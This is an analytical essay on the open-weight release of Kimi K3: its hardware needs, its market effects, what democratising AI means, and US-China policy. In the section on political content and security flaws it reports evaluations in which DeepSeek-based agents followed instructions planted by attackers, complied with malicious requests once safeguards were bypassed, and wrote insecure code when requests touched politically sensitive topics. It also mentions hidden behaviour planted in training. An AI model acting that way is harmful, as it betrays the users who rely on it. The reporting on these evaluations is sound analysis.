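Running K3 takes a lot of memory. Its 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, but the download is 1.56 terabytes, partly because the number format adds a scaling factor for every 32 weights. K3 is a mixture of experts, a network with many specialised parts, only a few of which work on each token. It uses about 104 billion weights for each token, under 4% of the total, but all the weights have to be in memory because the next token may need different parts.

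Many eight-chip servers have too little memory to run Moonshot AI's K3. Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor of computing power, says a single eight-chip server is not a realistic option, but its calculation uses chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288. Dell's copy of Moonshot AI's model card lists a B300 server as compatible, and Nvidia tested K3 on eight chips of the same generation.

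| Memory per chip | Memory of eight chips | Left after loading K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 141 GB (H200) | 1.13 TB | The weights do not fit |
| 192 GB | 1.54 TB | The weights just fail to fit |
| 288 GB (B300) | 2.30 TB | About 0.74 TB |

The remaining space has to hold the model's working memory of each conversation, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) explains. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more connected chips. Sixty-four B300s have about 18.4 terabytes of memory, and a single copy of the weights takes up only 1.56, which leaves roughly 260 gigabytes per chip for conversations. An eight-chip server leaves about 90 per chip. Both figures ignore other overheads, but a large operator can clearly serve more users per chip.

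Operators that serve many requests at once also get more output from the same hardware. The user who posted the deployment report ran K3 on two servers with sixteen H200 chips in total. The servers generated 16.8 tokens per second for a single request and a combined 147 for 54 simultaneous requests. Each person waited longer, but total output was almost nine times as high. Someone who runs K3 only for themselves leaves most of that capacity unused.

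One owner might have a single B300 server and another might have 10,000. The larger owner has 80,000 chips, which is still much less computing power than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If each server produces 100 million tokens a day, a round number chosen for illustration, the larger owner produces 10,000 times as many tokens as the smaller one. That ratio would be the same for any other output per server.

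| Tokens needed per task | Tasks per day, one server | Tasks per day, 10,000 servers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 1 million | 100 | 1 million |
| 100 million | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10 billion | One every 100 days | 100 |

The ratio is the same in every row, but it matters more when tasks use more tokens. At 10,000 tokens per task, the smaller owner can answer every question that a medium-sized company is likely to ask in a day, so the larger owner's extra capacity hardly matters to that company. At 10 billion tokens, the smaller owner finishes three or four tasks a year. If the two are competing to find flaws in each other's software, the larger owner has a much better chance, even though both have the same model.

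### When answers need more computation

Toby Ord argued in early 2025 that longer inference would make open weights less valuable. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), he approximates the computation a model uses over its lifetime as

C ≈ ND + P + dNI

where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the main training stage, P any later training, d the number of answers the model gives, and I the number of tokens per answer. A release spares the recipient ND and P, but the recipient, or a host that charges for it, still has to pay for dNI.

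Ord's rough figures for a model of GPT-4's generation are 10¹² weights and 10¹³ training tokens. Multiplying them gives a simplified measure of the compute used in the main training stage, 10²⁵ units. An organisation that uses the released weights to generate ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each will use 10²² units, a thousandth as much, so the release saves it nearly all the compute it would have needed to train and run the model itself. If each answer takes a million tokens, the organisation will use 10²⁵ units, as much as the training did, and the release saves it only about half.

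Longer inference also lets richer users buy better answers. Ord says that about a dollar a day used to buy everyone the same AI assistant. OpenAI then began charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference. Someone who downloads a model avoids such fees but still has to pay for the computation.

Identical weights can give unequal results. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, used a trained network to guide a search through possible moves. The final version was rated 5,185 with the search. Without it, the same network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. By the usual rating formula, the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it.

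Language models may gain much less than this, since a Go program can check exactly who has won. Ord expects inference to help most with tasks that have verifiable answers, such as some mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time. As a rule of thumb, he counts a tenfold increase in inference as worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. By that rule, 10,000 times as much inference would be worth about 600 times as much training computation. But he warns that many methods reach a limit where more inference adds nothing, although developers have been raising that limit quickly.

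Extra servers also help only when the work can be divided. Someone with 10,000 servers can try thousands of proofs or search thousands of programs for flaws at once. But extra servers don't speed up a single chain of reasoning, because each step depends on the last. At the 16.8 tokens per second measured on the H200 chips, a chain of 100 million tokens would take more than two months.

Ord's most striking conclusions also assume that training has more or less stalled at GPT-4's level while inference keeps growing, but training has not stalled. K3 has almost three times as many weights as his example, and its developer paid for training that its recipients did not have to repeat. His argument shows that a release loses value as answers need more computation, but the weights remain valuable.

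### Where small models are enough

A farmer who needs to identify a plant disease would gain little from a thousand times more inference if a small model already does the job. Mozilla found that the best open model that can run on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader on a general capability index, and the best that can run on a single chip scored 23 points below. The second gap is large, but a model that far behind the leader may still be able to do a particular job.

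Better small models could also reduce the need for long inference. Ord describes a process in which a developer lets a model reason at length, then trains a new model to reach the same answers directly. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, which is why its network could play at a professional level without search. If developers publish models trained like this, users get some of the benefit of that reasoning without repeating it. But each of these models can also use more inference, so the owner of many servers may keep an advantage on the hardest problems.

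A small laboratory could also devote its server to one important question for a month and use 3 billion tokens on it, while a company with 10,000 servers has customers to serve. Ord says inference is easier to spread across locations than training, so several small owners could pool their machines. He also thinks higher running costs might leave more room for small AI companies, because an industry with high fixed costs and low costs per additional customer tends to end up with a few very large companies.

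### Use, profit and decisions

Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of democratising AI: democratising its use, development, profits or governance. Many researchers who write about democratising AI do not make clear which they mean. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers that used the word and found that 59% did not explain how democratisation would come about and 75% did not give its purpose. Among those that gave a purpose, the main goals were wider access and use.

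Releasing a model's weights most clearly spreads the ability to use it. Anyone with enough hardware can run K3 without Moonshot's permission, and others can rent access from a host. A release also spreads part of development, since companies like Cursor can build on the model, but most of them still can't train a comparable one from scratch.

Releasing a model's weights may move profit from closed developers to users and smaller companies, but also to cloud providers and chip makers, whose markets are already among the most concentrated in the industry. Users save money when a free model replaces an expensive service, and Cursor can sell what it built. But chip owners earn money when others rent their chips to run the model, whichever company trained it, and longer answers increase the rental bill. K3's licence also gives Moonshot a chance to demand a share from large hosts.

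Seger and colleagues think governance should take precedence over the other three, because wider access is desirable only if it serves the interests and values of the people it affects. They give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs that could also design poisons. Few people need the tool, and a restricted group could use it to make medicines for everyone. If the public chose this arrangement, the decision about AI would be democratic even though it limited who could use the tool. When "democratisation" only means making something available to everyone, they prefer a plainer term such as "broad accessibility".

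Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, justified releasing its models by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues point out that he was not discussing who should make the high-stakes decision to release a model. Stability AI was also unelected, though a company that keeps its model closed has no better mandate. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) cites early experiments in which Meta and Anthropic consulted members of the public on how their systems should behave. These experiments were voluntary and only first steps.

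Releasing K3's weights weakens the veto that Moonshot, and any government with power over it, had over the model's use. That veto largely disappears rather than passing to the recipients, because each can set rules only for its own copies. The owner of one server, for example, cannot decide what the owner of 10,000 does with the model.

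## What has open release done to the AI market so far?

In nine months, open-weight models went from handling a small fraction of the work on one large AI marketplace to handling most of it, but customers there still spent more than three-quarters of their money on closed models. The marketplace is the AI Gateway run by Vercel, a company that provides tools and hosting for software developers. The gateway connects applications to hundreds of models, and developers can switch between them by changing one line of code. Vercel publishes monthly figures on how many tokens the models handled and what those tokens cost.

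### Usage and spending

| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | No figure |
| April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| September 2026 | Over 71% | About 23% |

The figures for April to July come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Those for August come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and those for December and September come from Banyan Hill, an investment newsletter. Reports differ slightly on the early months, with TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* giving 10% for December and TechCentral.ie giving 13% for April. Vercel warns that it may revise its figures for past months when its method changes.

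The first edition of the series, Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, drew on more than 200,000 teams. Consumer applications accounted for about 63% of their tokens in April but 43% of the cost. Vercel calculates cost from developers' list prices, so the figures don't reflect discounts. Its open-weight category covers four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) and leaves out Meta and Mistral. The data also excludes companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. Customers who buy directly from a closed developer are missing too, and Cadena 3's *Jev se convierte en el modelo de IA más adoptado de Vercel* cautions that the index may therefore understate the use of OpenAI and Anthropic. People who choose a service built for easy switching are probably more willing than most to switch.

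Tokens are also an imperfect measure of work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, K2.5, because it handles long tasks in many steps. A few customers with such tasks can greatly change the totals. In June, when open-weight models accounted for 29% of tokens, only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran such a model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

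The shift also appears on OpenRouter, a service similar to Vercel's. Among the models he could classify there, the investor Tunguz found that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of tokens. But OpenRouter attracts much the same kind of developer as Vercel, so this adds little evidence about large companies.

This seems hard to reconcile with the estimate by Tully and colleagues (2025) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through paid interfaces. Timing explains part of the difference, because the estimate dates from 2025 and open-weight models had only about 7% of Vercel's tokens at the end of that year. Tully and colleagues also looked at businesses, while most of Vercel's tokens come from consumer applications. And when a business runs a downloaded model on its own servers, it doesn't pay for access through an interface, so that use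 would not count. Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models and aims for 70% within a year. The company processes 45 billion tokens a day and says that open models it has adapted with its own data match or beat closed ones on its tasks.

Vercel's spending figures were close to the older estimate until the summer of 2026. The four largest closed developers received at least 93% of spending in each of the seven months before July, and 89% in July. Anyone who still cites 88% for the whole market late in 2026 is using a figure that predates most of the growth in open models.

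The September shares imply that a closed token cost about eight times as much as an open one on average, though customers were not necessarily buying the same thing. In April, Anthropic received 87% of spending on back-office agents, where a mistake can have legal or financial consequences, but far less of the spending on consumer applications. Vercel concludes that customers pay more per token when a wrong answer would do them more harm.

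### Do open models hold prices down?

A customer with an acceptable free alternative should be unwilling to pay much for a closed model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Demirer and colleagues and by Nagle and Yue, in which open-weight models cost 70% to 90% less to use than equally capable closed ones. Demirer and colleagues also found that open models' share of one marketplace changed with their relative price and ability, as expected if open and closed models compete. Since 2023, the number of organisations releasing open-weight models has grown faster than the number releasing closed ones, so new developers have been able to enter the market.

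The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July, mostly because customers moved to cheaper models. Vercel calculated that the average would have stayed almost flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. Three-quarters of the larger teams moved at least a tenth of their usage to different models that month, though some stayed with the same developer. OpenAI's average price per token fell to 58% of its June level because 85% of its added volume went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family.

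Anthropic's premium grew at first. Its tokens cost 3.4 times the average of all other developers' in June and 4.4 times in July, when it took 65% of spending on 30% of the volume. In August the average price on the gateway fell by another 23.2%, and nine in ten teams that had used Claude Fable 5 cut back. But more of them moved to Anthropic's Opus 5, at roughly half the price, than to any other model, and Anthropic still had 64% of spending. In September OpenAI charged twice as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, and within two days Astra accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models, TechCentral.ie reported. Customers with hard problems were evidently still willing to pay for the newest closed model.

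OpenAI and Anthropic both launched cheaper versions of their leading models in September, which Infostart describes as part of a price war with Chinese rivals. A later Vercel report put Anthropic's share of spending at about 32%, half its December level, while OpenAI's had risen from about 9% to 15%, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines*. OpenAI's gain could account for only a small part of Anthropic's loss. Open-weight models, whose share of spending had been under 4% in June, probably took a good part of the rest.

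A smaller share of spending need not mean lower revenue. Total spending on the gateway rose by 37% in July, so spending on models outside Vercel's open-weight category rose by roughly 30% even as their share fell. Infobae's *Un modelo de IA que no escribe texto* (2026) reports that spending on the big closed developers' models had grown tenfold by the time open models reached about a quarter of spending. The outlet suggests that the two kinds of model complement each other within the same companies, which may be right, though some of the growth must come from new customers joining Vercel.

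The claim that open models limit prices holds best for ordinary work. Tunguz calculates that the six models handling most of the tokens outside the frontier on OpenRouter give about 77% of the frontier's performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. A closed developer cannot charge much more than that for summarising emails, though it can charge a great deal for tasks at which those models fail. Nobody knows how much open models have lowered the prices of closed ones, because closed developers also compete with one another. For example, a customer might leave Fable 5 for Opus 5, which is also closed.

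### Why give away something so expensive to make?

A company can profit from free models by selling something people need to use them. Economists call such products complements, and when one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. Nvidia sells the chips that run models, whoever trained them. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Nvidia also paid nearly $13 billion in September 2026 for Hugging Face, the site from which most businesses get open models. Alibaba publishes models and rents out servers. A developer such as Mistral can sell companies help adapting a model to their needs.

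Giving a model away can also hurt a rival. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving away the kind of model OpenAI has to sell. Newer companies may want users. An unknown developer gains a reputation if its model spreads widely, and some people who try the free version will pay for a hosted one because running it themselves is too much trouble.

An invented example shows who gains when a cheap open model replaces a closed one. A customer pays $100 for work on a closed model. Chips and electricity take $15, and the developer receives the other $85 for everything else. A cloud host offers an equally good open model for $20, with the same computing costs.

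| Arrangement | Customer pays | Chips and electricity | Closed developer's share | Host's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | $100 | $15 | $85 | $0 |
| Open model, same use | $20 | $15 | $0 | $5 |
| Open model, twice the use | $40 | $30 | $0 | $10 |

The customer gains most, saving $60 even while using twice as much. Chip and electricity suppliers gain nothing from the switch itself but earn twice as much once usage doubles. The closed developer loses its entire $85, though some of that paid for training and salaries and was never profit.

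Nobody in the second and third rows pays the company that trained the open model. That company has to earn its money elsewhere, or run its own paid service and compete with hosts that paid nothing for training. The main weakness of open release as a lasting check on prices is that it depends on companies continuing to have a reason to fund it.

### How release policies have changed

Companies have often stopped releasing models when those models became valuable. OpenAI published GPT-1 with its code and weights, released GPT-2 in stages, and kept GPT-3 closed. It said it was growing more cautious because powerful models could do harm. Björkegren recounts that some observers noticed the secrecy began just as the models became commercially useful. The timing fits both a safety motive and a commercial one. OpenAI returned to open weights in 2025 with gpt-oss, but continued to sell its best models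 as a service.

Meta has moved back and forth between open and closed releases. It announced its first Llama model in February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone leaked them to the public, and Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down. That July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download, and by 2024 it was reporting nearly 350 million downloads of Llama models. According to Axios, Meta launched a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 as the successor to Llama 4. In August, according to the Hindustan Times, it released the open-weight Muse Glimmer, and Mark Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models.

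Eleven days after that release, an article in Fortune (2026) argued that Meta's retreat had left open models to Chinese developers and that no American company was regularly releasing frontier-class ones. Muse Glimmer does not refute this, because it is a single release and Meta had changed course twice in five months.

Chinese developers have also begun to hold more back. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models under permissive licences but sold its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. Moonshot tightened its licence between K2 and K3 and now requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, because it wants a share of what they earn from its model.

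There are signs that developers can earn money from open models. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90% of the growth in open-weight spending on Vercel's gateway in July, at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. But Moonshot did not publish the weights of its K3 model until 27 July, so no other host could undercut it for eleven of the model's sixteen days on sale that month. The July figures therefore show that customers will pay Moonshot for a good model, but they provide much less evidence about whether customers will keep paying once others can sell it.

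### Where the profit goes

Critics of the case for open release say that cheaper models only move profit from AI developers to chip makers and cloud companies. Several events in 2026 support this view. Besides Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter for $7.5 billion. Intermediaries like OpenRouter can benefit from cheap models if people use enough of them. Its revenue per token had fallen by about 60% since March as customers moved to cheap Chinese models, but the number of tokens nearly tripled, and Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that its revenue was growing by 29% a month.

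Hosts are in a weaker position than this argument usually assumes. Anyone with the right machines and, where the licence requires it, an agreement with the developer can offer the same weights, so customers have little reason to pay one host more than another. The investment firm Activant Capital thinks every layer of the business of running models is quickly becoming a commodity. If that is right, competition will eliminate hosts' margins, and the savings will go to customers or to the supplier that is hardest to replace, which for now is the chip supplier.

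Some of the money those suppliers receive is money they first invested in their customers, so sales to those customers are a poor guide to lasting profit. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in Milan on 16 November 2026 that cloud companies and chip makers had put more than $100 billion into AI developers and cloud start-ups, which then spend it on renting or buying chips from their investors. He called this "circular financing". According to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*, he said the investments are small for the companies making them but critical for those receiving them.

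The bond market offers some indirect evidence of what investors expect. Björkegren examined 23 open and 24 closed model releases between late 2022 and 2025. He measured how yields on long-term US government bonds (the interest rates investors earn on them) changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Many of these periods overlapped, so he also ran a regression that added up the effects of nearby releases and removed the general trend, and found slightly larger differences.

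In theory, interest rates rise when people expect to be much richer or expect a catastrophe, because they save less. An earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi looked almost entirely at closed models and found that yields fell, which is puzzling if AI progress raises expected growth. Björkegren's sample, which combines open and closed models, shows roughly no net effect. Investors may believe that open models spread the gains of AI more widely, or that they lead companies to borrow to build their own systems. The difference between open and closed models did not depend on how capable the models were, or on whether the open ones came from a Chinese developer.

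This evidence is weak because it covers only 47 events and the method assumes that the timing of releases is unrelated to other news that moves bond yields. Shares in American technology companies closely tied to AI may have done worse around open releases. That would be more direct evidence about profits, but Björkegren considers those results too noisy to rely on.

In a speech at Yale University on 12 November, Barr said that if a few AI companies dominate the market, the wealth of their owners and managers will surge. In that case, he said, large businesses will be able to keep paying for advanced AI while smaller ones lose customers to them, and a larger share of national income will go to capital instead of workers. He added that the leaders' advantage "may prove to be unprecedented", as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’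 In Labor Market*. Labour's share of US national income had fallen to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. That decline began in 2001, however, so modern AI cannot have caused most of it.

The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality* quotes Barr as saying that vigorous competition between AI companies had so far kept access fairly broad, and that smaller businesses could meet many of their needs with less advanced models. The evidence on prices supports him on this, though Pilz and colleagues argue that even a slightly better model can be worth a great deal in direct competition.

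## Does open release move power from American companies to China or to other states?

Chinese developers make most of the open-weight models that American companies now use. American developers of closed models are the first to lose from this, while the American companies that host the Chinese models and supply the chips gain. Whether the Chinese state gains too depends on what users still need from China once they have the weights.

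In August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to a congressional report summarised in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). The report also found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

In April 2026, two U.S. House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They wrote first to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The issue became urgent in mid-July, when Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights.

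The White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary spent weeks debating options that included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Uren (2026) wrote on 24 July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies. Beijing was apparently considering its own export restrictions, which could cover open-weight models.

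Also on 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models in his first post on X. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated the same day, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". About two dozen companies and groups signed it at first, and the list later grew to more than 200. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

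Moonshot published K3's weights on Monday 27 July. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that the model was the largest open-weight release so far. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter the same day. The administration then shelved the harsher options and turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials told the New York Times that they expected no tough measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September.

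### Arguments and interests

The letter never mentions China. Its signatories argued that open weights create competition between developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid being locked in to one provider. They wrote that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". They used "sovereignty" mainly to mean the independence of American organisations from their suppliers. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

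Amodei agreed with much of this. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would only shield American developers from competition. He pointed out that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked the government to stop selling powerful chips to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

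Almost everyone in the dispute had money at stake. Nvidia and the cloud companies that signed the letter profit when people run open models. DoorDash, another signatory, uses Chinese models in its operations. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to go public, had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI later signed the letter anyway. The Times also reported that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared OpenAI and Anthropic would lock in their market position.

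Anthropic's proposals would help its business even without a ban. Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would weaken its cheaper competitors, while chip controls would reduce Nvidia's sales. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell models or chips, though they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

### From sanctions to disclosure

Congress has so far preferred to promote American models and restrict what the government itself uses. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, introduced on 27 August according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026), passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), published by the sponsor's office, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to remove barriers to the use of American open models. The department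 would also have to assess leading models from foreign adversaries for data security, censorship, accuracy and help with weapons, and publish comparisons with American models. None of these provisions would forbid anyone to use a Chinese model. After the subcommittee vote, the bill still needed the approval of the full committee and both chambers. It will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027.

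The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, accused the bill's supporters of double standards for promoting American open models while publicising only the risks of foreign ones. This is a fair criticism of the bill's design. If the bill is meant to protect customers, applying the same tests to American models would also benefit them.

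A second bill, introduced on 1 October, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The House committees published their findings on 20 November. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they asked for a ban on Chinese models in government systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, but not in ordinary business use.

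The administration has been even more cautious. In November it was considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The aim would be to embarrass companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, while avoiding a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

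The government has gone further on hardware. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had also strengthened support in Congress for tighter chip controls. Restricting chips is closer to what Amodei had asked for than to a ban on the models.

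### Political content and security flaws

A state could gain from foreign use of its companies' models if those models still followed its political rules. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American ones did. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to abandon their task and follow instructions planted by an attacker. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

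In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when requests included certain politically sensitive details. The company gave R1 the same programming tasks with and without such details, using the raw weights so that no filter in DeepSeek's own service could affect the answers. R1's code had security flaws 19% of the time without these details, and about 27% of the time when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be a side effect of training the model to follow political rules, and did not conclude that anyone had planned it.

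These results show that content rules can remain in a model after it is downloaded. They show little about the models of 2026, which may behave better or worse. The government centre works for an administration that wants American models to win, so independent replications would be useful. Weak resistance to attackers is a general product flaw that gives Beijing no particular advantage unless its own hackers exploit it.

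Users can remove some of a model's political rules by retraining it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 300 topics censored in China. This worked because Perplexity knew which topics to look for. A hidden tendency that appeared only in rare circumstances would be much harder to find, particularly when the developer discloses little about its training data. *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) reports that by 2025, fewer than 40% of downloaded models came with meaningful information about that data.

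The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee warn that ordinary evaluations may miss such differences. Uren says they are vague about specific risks and replies that any AI system could have undetected flaws. DoorDash told the committees that it treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which is sensible whichever country a model comes from. The company also checks each file's cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. This confirms that nobody has changed the file since the developer published it, but it does not protect against something the developer put there.

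The political risk depends heavily on what a model is used for. A model that avoids the subject of Tibet can still sort restaurant complaints well, but this omission would matter a great deal in a school or a news service.

### Standards

China's government has made open models part of its foreign policy. On 17 July, Xi urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI and promised to help developing countries build AI capacity. A day earlier, according to the Atlantic Council, twenty-nine countries had founded a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. As the host of this body and the home of companies whose models are widely used, China is well placed to influence technical rules.

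Popular models can also set standards without a treaty. Kaffee and Longpre studied downloads from Hugging Face and found that American companies once accounted for well over half, but that their share fell and China's grew very quickly from early 2025. They expect widely used models to determine which languages work well and which countries' companies set technical defaults. Kaffee works for Hugging Face, which has a stake in open models being important, and people may download models without using them. But the shift they describe is consistent with the later usage figures.

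Open models may shift power to China most by creating demand for Chinese chips. Alibaba's cloud division said K3 was compatible with servers built around its own Zhenwu chips, and a platform using Huawei's Ascend chips also added support for it. If foreign customers later bought such servers because popular models ran well on them, China would gain a market that Nvidia now dominates. There is little sign of this yet in the United States, where hosts run K3 on Nvidia's chips.

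Influence of this kind can also disappear quickly. Meta's Llama was the obvious choice for many developers in 2024, but by late 2025 many had moved to Qwen or DeepSeek. Kaffee and Longpre acknowledge that leadership can change within one generation of models.

### The next release

The House committees worry most about dependence on Chinese models, which they compare with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after an official warning in 2012 because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and they note that Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with state support. Licences have also become stricter; K3's is an example.

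Lawfare draws a similar comparison with Ethiopia, which let a Chinese supplier build its telephone network and lost so much bargaining power that it later had to divide the work between that supplier and Huawei. The comparison is useful for a government that buys a whole package of data centres, financing and support, but it fits a downloaded model less well. A telephone network needs spare parts and maintenance from the company that built it, while a model file keeps working even if its developer cuts off all contact.

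The developer can withhold only its next model. That would hurt customers over time, but they can switch to another model, as many teams on Vercel's gateway did in July. A company like Cursor, which put a great deal of its own training into a Chinese base model, would have more to redo. The House committees think replacing a model can take months of work. That would be expensive, but it would take much less time than the years needed to remove Huawei's equipment.

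Beijing's leverage is therefore greatest when no good alternative exists, and using that leverage would encourage others to build one. Foreign customers of closed American models can lose access faster. The order against Fable 5 cut them off from a model they were already using. Congress and the administration have continued to consider limits on foreign access to advanced American models, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. A company in Brazil, for example, is less likely to lose access to a Chinese model it has downloaded than to an American model it rents.

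### Data

A Chinese developer's own website or app sends users' data to that developer. A House committee concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek's app and website acted as a direct channel for gathering intelligence on Americans, CyberScoop reported. China's government can compel companies under its jurisdiction to hand over their data, so the risk does not depend on DeepSeek's intentions.

Someone who runs the weights on their own machines does not have to send DeepSeek anything, because a file of weights cannot open a network connection by itself. An agent built on those weights and given unrestricted internet access could send data out, either because an attacker tricked it or because its training had a hidden purpose. Its owner can block and log those connections. A customer who uses an American host has to trust that host instead of the Chinese developer. A rule against sending sensitive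 data to Chinese services would therefore deal with most of this risk without restricting downloaded models.

### Independence with imported chips

For most countries, the alternative to Chinese models is American ones. A government that can run and change its own copy of a model depends less on either supplier, because neither can switch that copy off. Two national projects show how much independence this gives.

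Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Because the release was fully open, Swiss researchers can inspect every stage of the model's development and build a successor that depends on foreign companies only for hardware. That dependence is significant, because the supercomputer that trained Apertus runs on Nvidia chips. The largest version of Apertus also has only 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3, so users who need frontier capabilities still have to use foreign models.

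Singapore took a cheaper route. Its national AI programme adapts foreign open-weight models to Southeast Asian languages under the name SEA-LION. Earlier versions used models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 the programme released one based on Alibaba's Qwen. Being able to change suppliers made Singapore less dependent on each of them, although it still needed at least one of them to keep releasing models. It trained its first models on Nvidia chips rented from Amazon.

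Switzerland and Singapore still depend on hardware that the United States can restrict, and neither project changes that. In January 2025 the US government announced a rule that would have limited imports of advanced chips by most countries, including both of these. The next administration moved to rescind it in May, as *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts, but a later one could bring it back. Brookings (2026) identifies similar bottlenecks in minerals, energy, networks and skilled staff. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country works out where it depends on others and finds several suppliers for each need.

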